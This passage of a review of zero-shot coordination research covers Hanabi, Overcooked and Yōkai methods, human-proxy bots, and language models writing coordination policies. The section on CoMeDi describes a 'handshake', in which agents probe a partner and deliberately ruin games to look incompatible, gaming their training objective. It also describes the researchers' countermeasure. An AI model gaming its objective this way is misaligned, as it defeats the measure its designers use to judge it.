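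| Q-learner, all partners at once | 20.93 | 17.88 |

Training with five partners in sequence roughly doubled the plain Q-learner's score with partners it had not trained with, from 8.23 to 16.32. The agent with the top score gained much less from this training. It had already scored 17.84 beforehand, so the auxiliary task accounts for most of its result.

The comparison favors the SAD agents, since Nekoei and colleagues chose from each SAD method the agent that did best with these 20 partners. Agents trained with the auxiliary task scored about 17 on average, with or without Other-Play. However, the unseen partners weren't very different from the training partners. They came from the same pool, with the same network designs and some of the same methods.

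The learner's scores with future partners tended to rise when it began training with a new partner, then fall as it adapted too closely to that partner.

### Partners trained by other methods

*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) formally defined inter-algorithm cross-play and tested it with 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods. The last column below covers only partners trained with independent Q-learning, value decomposition or plain SAD, three methods that were not designed for play with unfamiliar partners.

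| Method | Same method | Other methods | Methods not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-Belief Learning agents scored highest when paired with each other and lowest when paired with other kinds of agents. Nothing in their training prepares them for a partner that uses hints differently. But many partners in this pool were almost impossible for any agent to interpret, since plain SAD agents averaged only 4.5 with SAD agents from other runs. Off-Belief Learning agents had done much better with Clone Bot, which imitates human players. Lucas and Allen warn against comparing inter-algorithm scores from different pools.

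Their own method, Any-Play, needs no ready-made partners. It trains two networks together, a "specializer" and an "accommodator". At the start of each game the specializer receives a random number $z$, which the accommodator cannot see and has to guess from the way its partner plays. Both receive the reward

$$R=R_{\text{game}}+\lambda\log q(z\mid o),$$

where $q(z\mid o)$ is the probability that the accommodator gives to the right number after observing $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the guessing task. The specializer therefore develops a recognisable style for each number, and the accommodator learns to play with all of them. Only the accommodator plays after training.

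Adding Any-Play raised agents' scores with partners trained by other methods by about one point, but lowered their self-play score from 24.1 to 22.5. Its results also depend on how many numbers it uses. In the cat-and-dog game, separately trained agents all found the safe plan with four numbers, one for each of Alice's actions, but some pairs failed with two, three, five or six.

If an agent can't be ready for every partner in advance, it could at least learn quickly from the first games. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured this in Hanabi with adaptation regret, the total number of points an agent loses while it gets used to a fixed partner:

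$$R_T(i,j)=T\,C_j^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}C^t_{ij}\right].$$

Here $C^t_{ij}$ is learner $i$'s score with partner $j$ in game $t$, and $C_j^*$ is the best possible score, taken to be 25. Off-Belief Learning agents again did badly at first with partners trained by other methods. They and the other leading agents then needed millions of interactions to adapt. With the most varied set of partners, a plain Q-learner started level with Off-Belief Learning, was ahead after 20,000 games and was behind after 200,000. Agents trained with Other-Play adapted less well than otherwise identical agents trained without it.

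These figures need careful interpretation. The paper refers to millions of samples in one place and millions of games in another, while its adaptation curves for Off-Belief Learning end at one million games. All the agents used ordinary Q-learning in the adaptation phase, regardless of how they were first trained, and none had been trained to adapt quickly. Better settings, including fewer games in parallel, helped, but no method adapted well in fewer than thousands of games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) addresses the problem with small samples of human play.

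### Making a pool diverse

The easiest way to get different partners is to vary the random seed. Fictitious Co-Play (2021) trains several self-play agents this way and keeps copies from earlier in their training, so the pool includes both weak and skilled partners. A final agent learns a best response to the whole pool. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, rebuilt the method with three copies from each of ten seeds, for a total of 30 partners. Lucas and Allen object that nothing in the method measures or ensures variety. Ten runs could produce agents that play in much the same way, and the early copies would differ from the finished agents mainly in skill.

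Maximum entropy population training adds a direct reward for variety. At each step, the partners in training receive

$$r_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{Ent}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_t)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of partners and the second term is the entropy of their average policy. If two partners always go left, this entropy is zero. If one goes left and the other right, it is at its maximum for two actions. Unfortunately, it is just as high if both toss a coin.

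Teams can act differently and still follow the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two kitchen teams that divide the work in the same way but walk along different routes. Statistical measures count these as different policies, although a cook from one team could join the other without trouble. The paper's method, CoMeDi, instead uses the score that agents get when they play together. It adds conventions one by one, and trains each new one to score well with itself and badly with the earlier convention it works best with.

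This creates an incentive to cheat. An agent can begin with an odd move, such as putting a plate in a strange place, and see whether its partner responds. If not, the partner must come from an earlier convention, and the agent can ruin the game on purpose. It then looks incompatible even if its ordinary play is the same as before. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake. To prevent it, they add games that start with a random mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing and switch without warning to pure self-play. After a failed handshake, the agent may still be in a game that it is supposed to win. The full loss for convention $n$ is

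$$-J(\pi_n,\pi_n)+\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)-\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible earlier convention and $J_M$ is the score in the mixed games.

In a small game, two players move along a line of five places and try to land on the same one. With no weight on mixed games ($\beta=0$), players stepped off the line, a heavily penalised move, in 16% of games where one used the first convention and the other used the second. At $\beta=0.5$ they no longer did this, and two players using the second convention played perfectly together. At $\beta=1$ the second convention produced exactly the same moves as the first in 24% of games, so the weight needs tuning.

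Sarkar and colleagues then built a pool of eight conventions for one Overcooked kitchen and trained an agent on it. With 25 people, the agent scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 without the mixed games, 2.24 for a statistical measure of diversity and 2.08 for self-play. People paired with an expert human scored 3.25. Training for incompatibility finds different conventions whether or not people use them, and much of this pool seems to have been unnecessary for these 25. In the records of play, the convention that most often matched a person's play best was the first one, which came from ordinary self-play, for 20 of the 25 people. Three of the eight conventions were almost never the best match.

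### The cost of comparing partners

CoMeDi has to try each new convention with all the earlier ones to find the most compatible. A pool of $n$ partners has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so 100 partners make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. In a game for three, 100 partners could form 161,700 different teams. Evaluation grows in the same way. Lucas and Allen tested their 128 agents in both seats and with themselves, which made 16,384 pairings and, at 2,500 games each, almost 41 million games.

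Fictitious Co-Play avoids the comparisons because its final agent, a best response to the pool, only has to train with each partner. A larger pool still means more partners to train and more ways of playing for the final agent to learn.

### Choosing among specialised responses

A single best response trained with a large pool can also fail to adapt to individual partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a 16-round guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob either guesses the number or passes. Each Alice has her own code, but Bob sees the right answer after every round, so he could work out the code. With a small pool of Alices, a single trained Bob did about as well as a method that chose among specialists. As the pool grew, he fell behind that method because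 he settled on a fixed compromise instead of learning to decode each partner.

Their remedy is to train several specialists and choose among them during the game.

1. Train ten pairs of agents, with small random rewards for events such as picking up a plate, so that they develop different habits.
2. Play every pair with every other. The similarity of two pairs is their cross-play score divided by the average of their self-play scores, so it is close to 1 if they lose little by swapping partners.
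3. Group similar pairs and train one best response for each group. The clustering program chooses the number of groups.
4. For each group, train a network that predicts what a partner will do next, such as fetch an onion or deliver a soup. Train one more on all the groups together.
5. During play, find the group whose network agrees best with the general one so far, and use that group's specialist.

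The comparison works because the general network adapts its predictions to the current partner. If the partner plays like group 2, the general network's predictions come to resemble those of group 2's network. The agent chooses a specialist again at every step, and its first choice is random because it has not yet observed the partner.

In Overcooked, the new agent did at least as well as a single best response in six of seven kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Ni and colleagues varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in the hardest kitchen. Both methods improved with more partners, and the specialists improved more. Training for each kitchen took about 2 GPU-hours for the ten partners, 1–2 for each specialist and 1–3 for all the prediction networks together. The designers had to list 44 intentions for the networks to predict, although the agent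 did nearly as well with a much shorter list.

ConventionPlay also groups its partners by how well they play together, but it trains a single agent that tests what its partner can do.

### Randomised reward shapings

Partners may also differ because their designers rewarded them differently. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) studies Overcooked agents that share a goal but receive different small rewards for intermediate steps, known as reward shapings. Each shaping gives a weight from 0 to 10 to each of six behaviors, such as putting an ingredient in a pot or standing near the plates.

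They chose ten shapings, trained a varied population and a best response for each, and let the ten best responses vote on every move. They compared four ways to choose the shapings: at random, with a stratified method that spreads each weight evenly over its range, with a small network that predicts which shapings will score well, and with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the main-task reward earned when playing with partners trained on unknown random shapings.

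| Agent | Random3 kitchen | Random0_Medium kitchen | Unident_S kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best response, standard shaping | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten votes, all with standard shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten votes, random shapings | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten votes, language model's choice | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten votes, network's choice | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ten votes, stratified choice | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

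Powell and colleagues report gains of 62.2% to 119.2% for the two best ways of choosing, measured against ten voters with the standard shaping. Voting alone had already more than tripled the score in the first kitchen, so the gain over a single agent comes from both the voting and the way of choosing. The stratified choice is more practical than the network, which first needed results from 41 trained populations. With either method, the ten populations trained for 100 million steps each. The test partners' rewards used the same six features as the pool's, so the results don't show what happens with a partner rewarded for something else.

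### State blocking

Kang and colleagues replaced the pool with a single network that can play many partners. In each round of training, the program picks one or more states $\tilde s$ from earlier games and penalises this network for coming near them:

$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network receives information about which states to avoid and has to do the task some other way. For instance, a cook whose usual path is blocked may go round the other side of the counter. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners. It gets the normal reward and no information about what is blocked.

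Blocking the only place to pick up plates would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state lowers the expected score, $\Delta V(\tilde s)$, and picks states to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s))$. It raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training, so it picks almost uniformly at first and later avoids blocking essential states.

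In one test, four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to cover four goals. The goals can be divided among them in 24 ways, and agents from separate training runs learn different ones. Ordinary PPO scored 990 in self-play but 77 in cross-play. The cross-play score was 236 with Fictitious Co-Play and 957 with state blocking. The next table gives cross-play scores in four Overcooked kitchens.

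| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Maximum entropy population | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, removing the blocked partners cut the score from 168 to 38, and picking blocked states uniformly cut it to 119. State blocking also had the highest average score with partners from other methods. In a study with 40 people, it scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

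Producing partners this way takes only 30 million training steps and requires no list of symmetries. The margin over the other methods may be somewhat inflated, because Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen. Every agent also sees the whole state in both games. Avoiding a place on a map leads an agent to a new route, but it is less clear what would lead a Hanabi player to a new way of using hints.

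### Many environments and few partners

Jha and colleagues introduced Cross-Environment Cooperation, which trains each agent only with a copy of itself and varies the task instead of the partner. They take their results as evidence against the common view that self-play cannot prepare agents to work with unfamiliar partners.

In the tests by Kang and colleagues, this method did much better than self-play in a single kitchen, but Fictitious Co-Play beat it in three of the four kitchens. This method also trained for 3 billion steps, 100 times as many as state blocking. Part of that training taught the agent to work in kitchens it has never seen, a skill the table doesn't measure. The designer needs no partners, but does need a program that generates suitable tasks. Such a program is easy to write for grid kitchens and harder to write for a card game with one set of rules.

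### Whether the pool covers later partners

Adding partners to a pool does not guarantee that it covers the strategies an agent needs to learn. In the lever game, self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever, so an agent trained with a pool of them has no incentive to learn that safe choice, however large the pool is.

Tests can overstate how well an agent coordinates with new partners if those partners come from the same source as the training pool. Ni and colleagues made their test and training partners with the same algorithm and the same kind of random rewards. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), an evaluation toolkit, treats the difference between training partners and later partners as the central difficulty of zero-shot coordination. It generates candidate test partners by rewarding them for particular behaviours, then selects a set of partners whose best responses differ. It scores an agent by how close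 it comes to the best response to each partner. The toolkit covers Overcooked and a football game, and its developers ran an experiment with people to check that its results agree with human evaluation.

This is a fairer test than using another seed of the same method. But a designer still has to decide which behaviours to reward, and may overlook the same habits when building the test as when building the pool.

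## The same methods in other games and with human-like partners

High-entropy and Off-Belief Learning agents now play two-player Hanabi almost as well with agents from other training runs as with copies of themselves, so scores in this game no longer distinguish the best methods. Researchers have started testing agents in other games and with Hanabi bots that follow human conventions. The leading methods score much lower in both kinds of test, and their ranking changes.

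### Yōkai: moving cards and a risky decision to stop

Ruhdorfer and colleagues released their Yōkai environment in 2025 and published it in 2026. The small version has nine face-down cards in three colours, and the players win if each colour ends up in one connected group. On each turn a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns up a hint card, which shows one or more colours, or places a hint card on one of the face-down cards. Nobody can move or look at the covered card again.

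Hints in Hanabi are always true, but in Yōkai a player may place a hint on a card that has none of the colours it shows, and a hint with several colours is ambiguous even when it is true. Players also have to learn from each other's moves. If you know that one card is blue, and your partner looks at it and a second card, then moves them together, you can infer that the second card is blue too. You then have to keep track of that card as the board changes.

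At the start of a turn, a player may end the game. If the groups are complete, the score is

$$S=5u+2r+c-w,$$

where $u$ is the number of hint cards still face down, $r$ the number turned up but not placed, and $c$ and $w$ the numbers placed correctly and wrongly. If the groups are incomplete, the players score nothing. Two players have four hint cards, so a pair that wins after placing all of them correctly scores only 4. A pair that stops after six turns, with three hints placed and one face down, can score 8.

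In the main tests, agents could keep seeing the colour of every card they had already looked at, which made the game easier. The table gives the two-player results over 12 seeds, with cross-play in the last two columns.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Games ended early | Share of those games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 35% | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 68% | 69% |
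| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 75% | 83% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 66% | 78% |

An agent that plays safe and never ends the game early scores 4 points, and some networks in the same study learned this strategy in self-play. In cross-play, high-entropy agents scored barely more than 4 points and Off-Belief Learning agents scored less. Agents often ended the game before the groups were complete. When ordinary PPO agents ended a game early, they won 92% of the time with a partner from the same run, but only half the time with a partner from another run.

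Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the card colours from each network's internal memory. The classifiers were less accurate in cross-play, so agents seem to lose track of the board when a partner plays differently. Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7 and won every game they ended early. Their average is higher than any method's cross-play score in the table, though the sample is small.

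### What each method lacked in Yōkai

Ruhdorfer and colleagues gave Other-Play only the two most obvious kinds of symmetry, board rotations and colour swaps, and did not try to find them all. Mirror images of the board, for example, also seem to leave the rules unchanged. Adding colour swaps to rotations did not improve the cross-play score, and nobody has shown that a full list of symmetries would close the remaining gap.

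Off-Belief Learning had the simulator access it needs in Yōkai, but it required more computation there than in Hanabi. Each imagined continuation has to run until the same player acts again. This takes two steps in two-player Hanabi but eight in two-player Yōkai, where each turn has four steps. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested the method only with two players, partly because of the computation required.

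The computation required doesn't explain the low two-player scores, because those agents finished training. Their self-play score rose from 4.0 at level 1 to 4.8 at level 5, while cross-play stayed between 2.1 and 2.8 with no steady trend. Ruhdorfer and colleagues don't explain this. Untruthful hints make the belief model's task harder, and this was, to their knowledge, the first use of the method outside Hanabi, so the implementation may also have room for improvement.

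High-entropy training needs no symmetries, simulator access or partners, but it failed in Yōkai because an entropy bonus strong enough to make agents from separate runs compatible also ruined their policies. With three players, the experimenters chose the lowest entropy coefficient at which self-play and cross-play scores matched. The scores matched, at 0.9, only because the agents ended the game on their first move. They won just the 3–4% of games in which the cards happened to start in the right groups.

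Other versions of Yōkai were harder still.

| Version | Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players | Ordinary PPO | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Three players | Other-Play | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Four players | Ordinary PPO | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Four players | High entropy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Four players | Other-Play | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 16 cards, two players | Ordinary PPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No memory aid, two players | Other-Play | 0.0 | 0.0 |
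| No memory aid, two players | Other-Play, larger memory | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With three players, agents trained with ordinary PPO clearly fail to coordinate with new partners, since they play well with their own. In the versions with four players, 16 cards or no memory aid, the agents did not learn the game, so their cross-play scores are little evidence about coordination. More computing time might help, since each run took 6 to 12 hours, much less than high-entropy training took in Hanabi, but Ruhdorfer and colleagues do not report longer runs.

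### Unfamiliar positions in the original Overcooked

Agents with compatible conventions can still score poorly in cross-play if they encounter signals they never saw in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can therefore name the animal whichever button she presses. Bobs trained by self-play still failed with unfamiliar Alices, because they had seen only the bulbs that their own partner used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all of these Alices.

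To find out how much of this happens in the original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each of five kitchens. They periodically paired the agents, saved every tenth state from these games, and started further self-play from the saved states, so no agent ever trained with another.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary starts | Cross-play, saved starts |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 |
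| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents from separate runs already worked well together. In the other three, experience of unfamiliar states removed much of the problem. This technique can't serve as a zero-shot method, because a designer would need the other designers' agents to collect the states. But it suggests another explanation for earlier results in these kitchens, since an agent that scores higher in Counter Circuit after training with a varied pool of partners may simply have encountered more states.

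### Overcooked V2: kitchens with hidden recipes

Overcooked V2 adds a problem that wider experience alone does not solve. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and only one of them can see which recipe to make. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen, each in two sizes:

- **Grounded Coordination** works like the cat-and-dog game. The cook who knows the recipe can pay to show it to the other by pressing a button, or can use a free private signal, such as leaving an ingredient on a counter.
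- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button, but the cooks can see whether each delivery was correct. Strangers have to try a signal, see what its receiver delivers, and settle on a meaning during the game.
- **Demo Cook** has neither the button nor the feedback. The cook who knows the recipe has to show it by putting a suitable ingredient in the pot.

Each cell in the table gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score. "Saved starts" is the training technique from the original Overcooked.

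| Kitchen | Ordinary PPO | Saved starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 | 64, 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164, −12 | 165, −16 | 121, −9 | 86, 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 121, −3 | 35, 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194, −30 | 137, −12 | 175, −11 | 95, 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 | 22, 1 |
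| Demo Cook Wide | 195, 40 | 192, 60 | 162, 62 | 45, 13 |

Saved starts made a large difference only in Demo Cook Simple. Across the six kitchens, Other-Play averaged 15 points in cross-play and Fictitious Co-Play averaged 16, both less than the reward for one correct dish. In recordings, the self-play agents stall with unfamiliar partners or repeatedly deliver the wrong dish.

The symmetries that Other-Play needs differ from kitchen to kitchen. Gessler and colleagues relabelled only the recipe ingredients and didn't show whether including more symmetries would help. In the Test-Time kitchens, Other-Play should in principle reward agents for working out a signal's meaning during the game, as it rewards "repeat after a match" in the lever game. The agents had a memory but still failed with partners they hadn't trained with, and the paper does not establish why.

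Gessler and colleagues suspect that their fairly small pool had too few partners for Fictitious Co-Play, but they did not test a larger one. Chirra and colleagues later tried maximum entropy population training and GAMMA, another method that trains with a population of partners. Both scored 17 or less in cross-play in every kitchen, except that maximum entropy population training scored 83 in Grounded Coordination Ring. In most kitchens these agents also scored close to zero in self-play. They had hardly learned to cook, so their results don't show whether the partners were varied enough.

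Gessler and colleagues did not run Off-Belief Learning, but they expected it to do well in the Grounded Coordination kitchens by learning to press the button, and to struggle in the Test-Time kitchens, where no signal has a meaning at the start.

### Bots trained on human games

Agents that coordinate with each other may still fail with people, but tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) instead offers four human proxy bots, two for two-player Hanabi and two for the three-player game. Their developers built them using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, played on hanab.live by people who followed a shared system called the H-group conventions.

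A network first learned to predict the human moves. Such an imitator breaks down in positions that its data do not cover, and the three-player imitators scored zero in 66% and 76% of their games. The developers therefore continued with self-play, using the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{imitator}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{bot}}\right).$$

The second term grows as the bot's choices move away from the imitator's, and $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3. After this training, the bots scored zero in fewer than 1% of games. A bot trained without the second term coordinated poorly with the human-like agents. The finished two-player bots chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitators did. They gave hints about as often as people. The developers have not yet tested the bots with people, so it is still partly unclear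 how well they substitute for human partners.

Outside researchers can't download the bots. They register a test in advance and get 1,000 games with them, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the bots' habits. Researchers can train on a public sample of 3,079 human games. The first leaderboard compared methods with and without human data.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
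|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitator | Public sample | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play | Public sample | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| PPO self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation alone | Public sample | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitator | Full data | 22.59 | 18.80 |
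| The bots themselves | Full data | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-Belief Learning scored highest among the two-player methods that did not use the full data, although it was trained without human games. It has no three-player score because the developers had no trained agents for that version. The best response to an imitator scored 3 points higher with two players and 7 higher with three when it could use the full data, so without that data it lacked good examples of its future partners.

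Fictitious Co-Play used a pool of 144 partners, four saved versions from each of 36 runs, and the developers had enough computing time to train only one final agent on it. All the partners came from self-play, which does nothing to lead agents towards the H-group conventions. Other-Play had the colour symmetries it needs, so a lack of symmetries probably does not explain its result. Its median two-player score was 19 but its mean was only 13.91, because many games went well and others scored very low. The Other-Play agent also had no memory of earlier turns, and the leaderboard does not separate the effect of this handicap from that of the method.

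### High cross-play without human conventions

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues tested the strongest Hanabi agents with the AH2AC2 bots and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that Hanabi enthusiasts developed to play by the H-group conventions. They set the Will-Hanabi bot to the first level of those conventions.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
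|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, 4 levels | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, 6 levels | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The AH2AC2 bots averaged 23.80 with each other in this test, about a point more than on the first leaderboard, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

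High-entropy agents had the best cross-play score and the worst score with the AH2AC2 bots. They beat ordinary PPO by almost 9 points in cross-play but did no better with the bots. This is probably because their runs all settle on one way of hinting, which raises the cross-play score even if no outsider hints that way. The standard errors fit this explanation, since ordinary PPO agents' scores with the bots varied a lot (±1.54), while high-entropy agents all did about equally badly (±0.09).

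The two versions of Off-Belief Learning show the same problem. The six-level version scored slightly higher than the four-level version in cross-play but almost 5 points lower with the AH2AC2 bots. The extra levels may not be the cause of the drop, because the two versions also used different learning algorithms.

All four methods scored below 6 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Under the bot's conventions, a hint often means that the receiver should play one particular card among those it points out. A partner that gives a hint only to share information can therefore cause the bot to play a wrong card and lose a life. The AH2AC2 bots have a memory and can take a partner's unexpected moves into account. This may explain why agents did better with them, but Chirra and colleagues don't test it.

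The pattern was similar with more players. In cross-play, PPO agents scored 24.59 with three players, 24.43 with four and 23.60 with five. With the Will-Hanabi bot, they scored 7.18, 8.85 and 11.94. The three-player agents never began a finesse, while the Will-Hanabi bot began one at 56.5% of its opportunities. These opportunities came up on fewer than 1 in 200 turns, so this convention alone can't explain the gap in scores.

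To learn which of several workable conventions people use, an agent needs human partners, records of their play or a description of their conventions. A longer list of symmetries, a resettable simulator or more computing time would not provide this information.

### One agent for two to five players

Most Hanabi agents work with only one player count. Their input is a fixed-length string of bits and their output is a fixed list of actions, and both depend on the number of players. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) replaces both with short texts. Its agent, R3D2, encodes a description of the game and a description of each legal action, such as "reveal blue 2", and combines the two to estimate the action's value, so it can compare any number of actions. R3D2 encodes the texts with a small pretrained language model, whose weights continue to change during training.

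R3D2 trains only by self-play. In two-player Hanabi, it scored about as well with agents from other training runs (cross-play) as with copies of itself. With three to five players, it stayed above 15 points in both self-play and cross-play, while ordinary Q-learning and Other-Play scored higher in self-play but did poorly in cross-play. An R3D2 agent trained on all player counts at once, with the same training budget as an agent trained on one, played competitively at every count. Agents trained with different numbers of players could also play together as a team.

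High-entropy training reaches higher cross-play scores than R3D2 with three to five players, but it needs a separate agent and a suitable entropy coefficient for each number of players. A single R3D2 agent can play with all of these numbers. R3D2 also did better than Off-Belief Learning when paired with ordinary self-play agents.

Sudhakar and colleagues attribute R3D2's cross-play results to its use of text, since two situations that differ only by a colour swap have almost the same description. An agent that read text but chose from a fixed list of actions did better in cross-play than one that read bits and worse than R3D2, so the flexible action list contributes too. The shared language model is another possible cause, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights, which might lead separate runs to the same arbitrary choices. Under Treutlein and colleagues' stricter rules,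 designers could not share such weights. Sudhakar and colleagues compared pretrained with random weights, but they report the effect on learning speed, not on cross-play.

R3D2 works without a list of symmetries, a resettable simulator or a pool of partners, but the game must be describable in short texts. Games with images or continuous movements would require a different design. R3D2 coordinated well with Off-Belief Learning agents, but Sudhakar and colleagues did not test it with people or with bots trained on human games.

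## Language models that write the policies

R3D2 reads Hanabi as text but still has to learn the game by playing it. A large language model can start from a written description of the rules, then either choose each action itself or write a program that plays. Researchers at the University of Oxford tested this in two papers released in November 2026. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models failed to coordinate even in tiny games. But when Chirra and colleagues let newer models test and revise their programs, the best of these beat every specialised method in Overcooked V2 and Yōkai.

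### Failures in small games

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the game so far, then names its next action. A code agent reads the rules and writes a Python program for both roles in a single answer, without being able to run it. The researchers explained cross-play in the prompts and asked for policies that would score well in it.

Each of the nine games isolates one difficulty. In Narrow Tunnel, for example, two players must pass each other where only one fits, and they lose a point for every step. Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats the cat-and-dog problem for ten rounds with neutral labels, so the players have time to establish a code. The table gives average scores for programs written by five models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

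| Game | Self-play | Separate runs of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric version | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Giving up some points to reveal the answer would have guaranteed a score of 5 in the cat-and-dog game and 50 in Ad-Hoc Conventions. The models usually recognised this option but rejected it because of the lost points. In one cat-and-dog game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that nothing favoured either meaning of the light, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that the natural convention was "light on = dog".

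The programs also followed conflicting conventions. Some listed cat before dog and on before off, then matched them in order, so a lit bulb meant cat. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so an unlit bulb meant cat. In Narrow Tunnel, a program by Claude Opus 4.5 made the player heading right wait, while one by GPT-5.2 gave that player priority. If Claude's program heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait.

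### What names and reasoning effort change

Renaming the actions changed what the text agents did, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Hayler and colleagues asked each model for its move 100 times in the same position, then renamed "light on" and "light off" as red and blue lights. After the renaming, GPT models gave up points to reveal the animal more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did so less often. When the researchers translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point. Translation can also reverse a code based on alphabetical order, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* (cat) comes after *Hund* (dog) in German.

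Names can also help programs coordinate. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, the first player can use the letters A and C to signal which of two cards they hold. Most programs matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, and they averaged 9.5 points with programs by other models. A method that ignores names would have to take the safe option, worth 8. In another game, one lever was worth slightly more than the others and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Choosing either lever would have worked if every model had done the same, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one worth the most.

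More capable models did not reliably coordinate better. Qwen3-14B found the safe plan in the cat-and-dog game, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so at most 11% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, its rate fell to about 5%. Instead, it nearly always turned the light on for both animals, so it didn't have a consistent code even with itself.

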